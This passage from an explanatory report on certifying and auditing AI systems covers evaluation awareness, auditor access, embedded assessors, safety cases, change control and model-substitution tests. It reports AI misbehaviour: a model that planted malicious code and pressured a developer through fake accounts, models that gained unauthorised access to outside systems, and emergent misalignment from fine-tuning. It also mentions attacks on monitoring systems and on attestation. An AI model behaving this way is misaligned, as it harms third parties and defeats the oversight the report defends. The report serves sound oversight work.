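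A larger sample does little to fix this. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model recognises 96 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those. Then only about 120 of 3,000 failure-free trials show how it behaves in ordinary use. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/120, or 1 in 40, instead of 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, running more trials does not help.

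A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that real people relied on. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

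When a model recognises a test, good behaviour therefore counts for much less in its favour, though bad behaviour still counts against it. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in such tests because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Both explanations predict the same outputs, so a certifier who sees only outputs can't tell which is right.

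### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, makes the general case that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internals and alter a copy. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. The table divides outside-the-box access in two, because developers are often more willing to share documents than to let auditors examine their logs and question their staff.

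| Access | What the certifier can do | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit inputs and read the results | This version gave these results on these inputs |
| Model internals | Read internal states, search for failures with the model's own gradients, retrain a copy | Strong attempts to draw out hidden behaviour found none |
| Training records | Examine data, rewards, earlier versions and the developer's own test results | The developer did not train the model on the test or leave out bad results |
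| Staff and internal deployment logs | Question employees and read records of real use | The model behaved this way at work, and the company responded as it says it does |

A laboratory can calculate the ratio between women's and men's shortlisting rates from the hiring tool's outputs alone. With access to the model, it could also find out that the score drops whenever a CV contains a career break, and so predict failures on CVs it never submitted. Casper and colleagues stress that an auditor who sees only outputs can find a fault but often can't explain it or judge how far it extends.

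Access to a model's internals also gives auditors the most direct way to study evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. An auditor can weaken the internal signal that accompanies this recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the test result deserves more trust. The method depends on the auditor finding the right signal, and nobody can yet read a large model's internal states completely.

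Training records matter because some dangers arise before there is a finished model to test. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that the recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. The paper adds that a model may do harm while its developer uses it internally, long before release, and that many risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model.

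Anthropic's experience illustrates the value of logs, and how an outsider's request for them can expose a gap in a company's own search. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August staff found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. They were gathering records for an outside evaluator, who had not yet examined any of them. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

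Access to staff and internal systems also lets outsiders test the safeguards by attacking them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists two such exercises in 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Another employee later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. In both exercises they found new vulnerabilities that questioning the finished models could not have revealed.

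*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, turns such differences into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. These run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The scale adds to Casper and colleagues' categories because an auditor may have seen many documents and still depend on the company's word that they are complete. Volkswagen, for example, could have supplied extensive documentation. If a certificate stated its assurance level, readers would at least know how much deception the audit could have withstood.

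### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models. According to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page document raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment (AI acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

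The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

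Limited capabilities protect the public only until Anthropic trains a more capable model, and the reviewers doubted that the company's methods would reveal when that protection had gone. The verdict of "low" alone does not convey this doubt, which is the most useful part of the review.

Jurkovic and colleagues had little access. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but if it had blocked the review, the public might never have heard of it.

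### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company hardware, workspace and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, as 春夏冬 reported in the Japanese newspaper article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can still require redactions of certain sensitive material.

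The first large result concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

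Access to the private report made a visible difference. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the evidence.

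OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will examine whether models try to subvert their developer's control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception. For comparison, the table includes an ordinary pre-release evaluation, METR's (2026) test of Claude Mythos 5.2.

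| Assessment | Access | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5.2 | The model through its programming interface, plus some company information | Could review and edit the text, which METR then signed off |
| METR's October review | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction |
| METR's research assessment at Anthropic | Over eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Redaction of non-public information, but METR may disclose that this happened and whether its findings depended on it |
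| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information and requests for delay, but Apollo may explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing internal tests | Redaction of confidential information and requests for delay |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of the pledge. The access is still considerable, since the assessors may consult internal models, source code and training data, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*. But the assessors work within an agreed scope, and may have to ask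 permission to follow up anything worrying they find outside it.

None of these arrangements produces a certificate, because no outside standard defines what the developer has to achieve. They are also hard to repeat. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun eleven weeks of interviews the way a second laboratory can rerun a test of shortlisting rates. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reports.

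### Safety cases in place of a pass mark

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of oil platforms in British waters have had to submit them since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The method suits risks for which no numerical pass mark exists. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, and a reviewer looks for weak claims.

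Anthropic's risk reports are close to this form. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published the company's first such argument about misalignment, together with an internal review and one by METR. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), builds its misalignment section from eight claims. Slightly simplified, they include these:

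- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that the company hasn't noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model is misaligned in ways the company knows about, or only in certain contexts, safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe.
- The company has considered the right threats.

A reviewer can check whether the evidence exists, whether it supports the claim it accompanies and whether the public version leaves out anything that would change a reader's mind. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave the evaluators both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. Reviewers sometimes reject the argument, as METR (2026) did in May when it concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated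 research was very low.

Reviewers can also look for claims that could fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that tests miss a dangerous tendency and a 10 per cent chance that monitoring fails to stop the resulting harm. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is 1 per cent. But a model that recognises tests might behave well both in tests of its character and in trials of the monitoring. Both would then look better than they are, and the probability that both fail could be close to 10 per cent. A reviewer can point out this dependence but can't easily measure it. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

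The hardest claim to review is that the list of threats is complete. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had prepared a safety case for it, with an independent adviser involved. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, and that those who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A developer that has already decided to release a model faces the same temptation to assume the model is safe.

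A safety case also gives less consistent results than a test against a pass mark, because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. For the hiring tool, a pass mark is clearly better. For a risk such as loss of control, there is no good pass mark, and publishing an argument with a critical review is more honest than setting an arbitrary score. The reviewer should give separate verdicts on the conclusion and the argument, because they can differ, as in METR's October review, which found the conclusion probably right and the argument inadequate.

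### Why developers limit access

Developers have real reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Customers' conversations contain private data. Each additional person with access is another target for thieves. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one of them the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

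Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model's internals without taking a copy away. A developer can let them run their tools through a restricted interface or on computers at its own offices, and can bind them to confidentiality duties like those financial auditors accept. OpenAI's pilot includes a secure on-site environment, and the Illinois audit law lets a developer keep sensitive documents on its premises. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to control where and how auditors work, but not to restrict them to a model's outputs.

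Sensitivity can be a reason to redact what the auditor publishes, but the developer decides what is sensitive and benefits if embarrassing evidence counts as such. According to Bot Mutiny, METR stated that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of research. METR has the right to disclose this, so it can warn readers, but they still have to take its conclusions largely on trust. If a government body with the necessary security clearance received an unredacted copy, it could check both the conclusions and the redactions.

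Deep access can also bias assessors, because those who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their outlook or hope to join them. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Without a legal right of access, even an assessor that refuses payment isn't fully independent, because the developer can decline to renew its access after a harsh report.

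## Keeping a certificate valid after the system changes

A certificate describes one version of a system at one time. If a laboratory tested version 3.1 of the hiring tool and the provider now sells version 3.4, somebody has to decide whether the differences matter. Somebody also has to find out about the changes, which is harder when another company makes them.

### How a certified system changes

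| Change | Who makes it | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The provider | Every quarter it adds recent applications to the training data |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples | A customer | A supermarket chain trains its copy on the people it hired in the past |
| An update to the underlying model | A supplier | The company whose language model reads the CVs replaces it with a newer one |
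| New instructions or tools | The provider or a customer | A recruiter tells the model to prefer "steady careers", or lets it search the web for applicants' names |
| New users | Nobody changes the software | A hospital buys a tool that the laboratory tested on customer-service applicants |

A supplier's update is the easiest change to miss. Suppose the tool sends each CV to a supplier's language model, which returns a summary. The provider's software then turns the summary into a score. At certification, the tool shortlisted an average of 42 men and 38 women out of every 400 applicants, half of them women, so the women's rate was 0.90 times the men's.

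In March the supplier switches to a newer model that writes fuller summaries. These summaries mention career breaks, which the old model usually left out, and the provider's software counts a break as missing experience. Seven women drop off the average shortlist, and five men and two other women take their places. The average shortlist now contains 47 men and 33 women, and the ratio has fallen to 0.70, although the provider changed nothing.

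The provider could have prevented this by paying for a fixed version of the model and testing the new one before switching. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, though, so the provider also needs a contract that gives it enough notice to run the tests.

### A small change with large effects

Certifiers can't assume that a small change to an AI system will have a small effect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. This training greatly changed the model's answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

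On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security class. A certifier who checked only the code in the training data, and not the users' requests, would therefore have missed why the same code led to different behaviour.

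The researchers chose questions that brought out the effect, so the 20 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary use. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent. The researchers did not test hiring tools, so the experiment does not show that the supermarket's fine-tuning would make its copy hostile. But it is good evidence that the amount of new training is a poor guide to whether a model needs new tests.

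Regulators are tempted to use such measures because they are easy to apply. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples uses a tiny fraction of that. The threshold may be sensible for assigning documentation duties, but regulators shouldn't use it to decide who has to test.

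### When the law requires a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, which the July 2026 amendment left alone, a change after sale is substantial if two conditions hold:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment;
- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements in Section 2, or it alters the intended purpose.

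The supplier's update in March was unplanned, but it is hard to tell whether it affected compliance. The Act sets no minimum ratio, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 doesn't settle the question. If a standard required at least 0.8, the system would no longer meet it. A vague requirement therefore makes compliance hard to judge both at the original assessment and at every update.

The provider also can't know the new ratio until it reruns its bias tests, so it has to do part of an assessment to find out whether it needs one. No outsider confirms its answer, because hiring tools go through internal control. But if the company that sells face recognition to stadiums holds a notified body's certificate, it must report planned changes that could affect compliance.

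Customers can trigger these duties too. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the supermarket's fine-tuning counts as substantial, the supermarket has to assess its own version. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies the help a new provider can expect from the original one, including technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Without this help, an employer that only bought the tool would have little to assess.

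### Changes planned in advance

A provider that retrains its tool every quarter can't repeat the whole procedure each time. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file at the initial assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). When the FDA (2024) announced the final text, it recommended that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer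 can make the listed changes without a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures in X-rays. Its plan allows it to release versions retrained on images from new scanners, provided that each version finds at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a reserved set of images. If the company also wants the software to detect lung tumours, it needs a new application whatever the test results, because a plan can't extend a device to a new intended use.

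The hiring tool's plan could follow the same pattern. It might let the provider adopt a new version of the supplier's model only if women's rate is at least 0.8 times men's on 2,400 applications from each sex. The March update, with a ratio of 0.70, would almost certainly have failed, and the provider would have kept the old model. The plan would not cover a version that ranks existing staff for promotion.

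Such a plan protects people only if each new version is compared with the certified version, because ten updates that each lower the ratio by 0.01 from the previous version lower it by 0.10 in total. It also works only if the test applications are replaced regularly. Otherwise, the provider will gradually select versions that happen to do well on them.

The American arrangement is stronger in one respect, because the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. The provider of a European hiring tool writes its own plan, assesses it and then decides whether a change falls within it. Such a provider could write a plan general enough to cover almost any change. Market surveillance authorities should therefore accept an advance plan only if it states what will change, which tests will follow and what result would stop the release.

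### Checking that the deployed model is the certified one

Everything so far assumes that the provider discloses changes. A certifier can also check for them itself. The cheapest way, which costs almost nothing, is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short code that a standard algorithm calculates from a file, and changing even one of the billions of numbers in a model produces a completely different hash. The certifier can record the hashes of the model, the instructions, the settings and the surrounding code, then recalculate them at the next visit.

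A matching hash proves that the provider still has the certified file, but not that it uses that file to answer employers' requests. A hash also doesn't show whether a change is important. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware changes the hash even if the rankings stay the same. A provider that uses its supplier's model over the internet doesn't have the file, so it can't compute the hash.

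**Attestation by trusted hardware** shows whether the running file matches the stored one. A processor measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The employer's computer can verify the signature before it sends any CVs. In a 2024 benchmark, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent.

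Someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret attestation keys and could forge the signed statements. A provider that runs its own servers has the access this attack needs, so attestation is better evidence when an independent cloud company hosts the tool. It covers the supplier's model only if the supplier also offers attestation.

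**Statistical tests** need no cooperation from the provider, since they use only the text a service returns. They are mainly used to catch a company that bills customers for one model but answers some requests with a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, point out that the test prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest company could otherwise recognise them and answer them with the model it bills for.

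Harmless settings cause much of the difficulty. Honest companies run the same model with different degrees of randomness, penalties for repeated words and default instructions, all of which change the text. Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) designed *API-TAIL* to separate such differences from substitution:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts to the service and collect one answer to each.
2. Run the advertised model locally and calculate how surprising it finds each answer.
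3. Adjust the assumed randomness until the scores centre on zero for the whole batch. This absorbs settings that affect every answer alike.
4. Count the answers that remain very surprising, and raise the alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

The score for an answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where the sums run over the words or word fragments in the answer, s is how surprising the model finds each one, H is the surprise it would expect at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. An answer counts as suspicious if z is above 3. Depending on the model and the type of answer, the alarm goes off at more than 5 to 8 suspicious answers out of 200.

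The test's highest false alarm rate on 26 ordinary commercial services was 6.9 per cent. To measure detection, the researchers replaced about 10 per cent of the answers with answers from another model. The table shows how often the test detected these replacements when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another developer | 100% | 100% |
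| A smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| The previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| The previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so a certifier could run it every night. In the same comparison on short answers, Zhu and colleagues' test detected none of the substitutions. A rival team produced that result with its own adaptation of their method, and set the threshold high enough to tolerate all the honest settings.

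The bottom rows matter most for certification because the most common change to a certified system is from one release to the next, and the test is weakest on such changes. Mei and colleagues replaced at most a quarter of the answers, but a supplier that updates its model for everyone shifts the whole batch, and step 3 might absorb part of that shift. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, which developers of closed models don't publish.

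A pass would mean only that the service probably runs the advertised model. The test tolerates compressed models and some default instructions, either of which could alter how a hiring tool ranks people. It flagged a service that openly added its own instructions in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. These flags are a nuisance for a customer checking a bill, but a certifier would want to know about the added instructions.

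For the hiring tool, an unannounced test through an employer's account is simpler, because the tool returns scores. If it always gives the same CV the same score, any difference from the certified version's scores reveals a change. A test with 300 CVs has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of missing an update that alters only 1 per cent of scores.

### Monitoring, suspension and withdrawal

A certified model's results can get worse even if the model stays the same, because applicants and jobs change. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Usually only the provider has enough data. After the March update, one employer with 400 applicants would calculate a ratio of 0.70 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.47 to 1.05, which is too wide to show a problem. A provider that pooled data from ten such employers would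 get an interval from 0.62 to just under 0.80, and could detect the problem within one round of recruitment.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights also count, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool can qualify. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and it is shorter for deaths and the most serious disruptions. Because the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware, providers have a reason not to calculate shortlisting rates that could reveal discrimination. Requiring them to send these rates to the authority every quarter would remove that reason.

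When a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it sets a deadline for correction. If the provider doesn't fix the problem, the body restricts, suspends or withdraws the certificate. Certifiers of management systems have similar powers, which they use mainly after surveillance audits. A hiring tool that went through internal control has no certificate to suspend, so the market surveillance authority has to act against the product itself. Withdrawing a system stops further sales, while recalling it means that the copies customers already have are returned, taken out of service or disabled.

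Recalling software that runs on the provider's servers takes minutes, but the employers using it may be in the middle of recruiting. Going back to the last certified version is often better, if it still works and doesn't share the fault. A certification scheme should make providers keep that version ready to run. It should also tell customers when a certificate lapses, because an employer that checked the certificate before buying will rarely check it again.

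### The UN regulation on automated driving

New UN rules for driverless vehicles combine most of the methods in one scheme. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved them on 24 June 2026, with support from markets including China, the EU, Japan and the United States. The rules have two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

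Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, although UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect around 30 January 2027. The global technical regulation binds a country only once that country writes it into its own rules. The law firm Sidley, discussing the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States almost certainly won't do so.

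| Part of the scheme | What the manufacturer has to do | A possible equivalent for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the safety management system | Control safety from development to use, with internal and external audits | An audit of how the provider tests and approves releases |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk on stated roads, in stated weather and traffic | An argument that the tool is fair for named jobs and countries |
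| Tests | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulations are credible | Paired CVs in a laboratory, then a pilot with a few employers |
| In-service reporting | Record driving data, investigate safety problems and report them | Quarterly shortlisting rates for each group |

Each part helps correct the others. Suppose the manufacturer claims in its safety case that the cars detect cyclists at dusk, based largely on simulation, and reports from the road show late braking. The manufacturer has to investigate, revise its list of hazards and support the claim with better evidence. An authority that doubts the claim can demand a demonstration or more tests. A certificate based on a single test before sale provides no way to make these corrections.

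The scheme relies heavily on judgement. It requires that the system "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley found no numerical performance limits in the draft. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting explained that the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on pass/fail criteria, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Relying on judgement is defensible because driving is so varied that a car could pass any fixed list of tests and still fail in a situation the list didn't cover.

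It becomes risky when combined with mutual recognition. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on approval authorities' competence also apply to countries that receive another country's approvals. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A manufacturer could therefore look for the authority that is easiest to persuade, just as a provider can look for a lenient certifier. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance issued on 13 November 2026 aims to make authorities interpret the rules in the same way. The guidance has much to clarify, since a British paper from September listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no instructions for assessing them.

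According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands presented a plan in October for an AI management system that would cover data, testing and change control, so that authorities would not have to approve each new model again. This would save them much work, but they would depend on the manufacturer's own procedures for changes that alter how a car drives. Japan has raised a related concern about "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Investigators struggle to trace the cause of an accident in such a model, and retraining it to fix one fault could affect any other part of its driving. A sensible compromise would let manufacturers release updates under an audited procedure, but require every version to pass the same set of safety tests before release.

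Authorities also need warning signs that appear before people get hurt. The European Commission examined a US collection of driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance a car keeps from the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88 (AUROC is also the measure used for the sepsis models). If that distance shrinks across a fleet after an update, the manufacturer can act before crashes increase. For the hiring tool, a similar warning sign might be how often recruiters interview candidates the tool ranked low. If that rate doubles in the month after an update, the provider should rerun its tests without waiting for a complaint.
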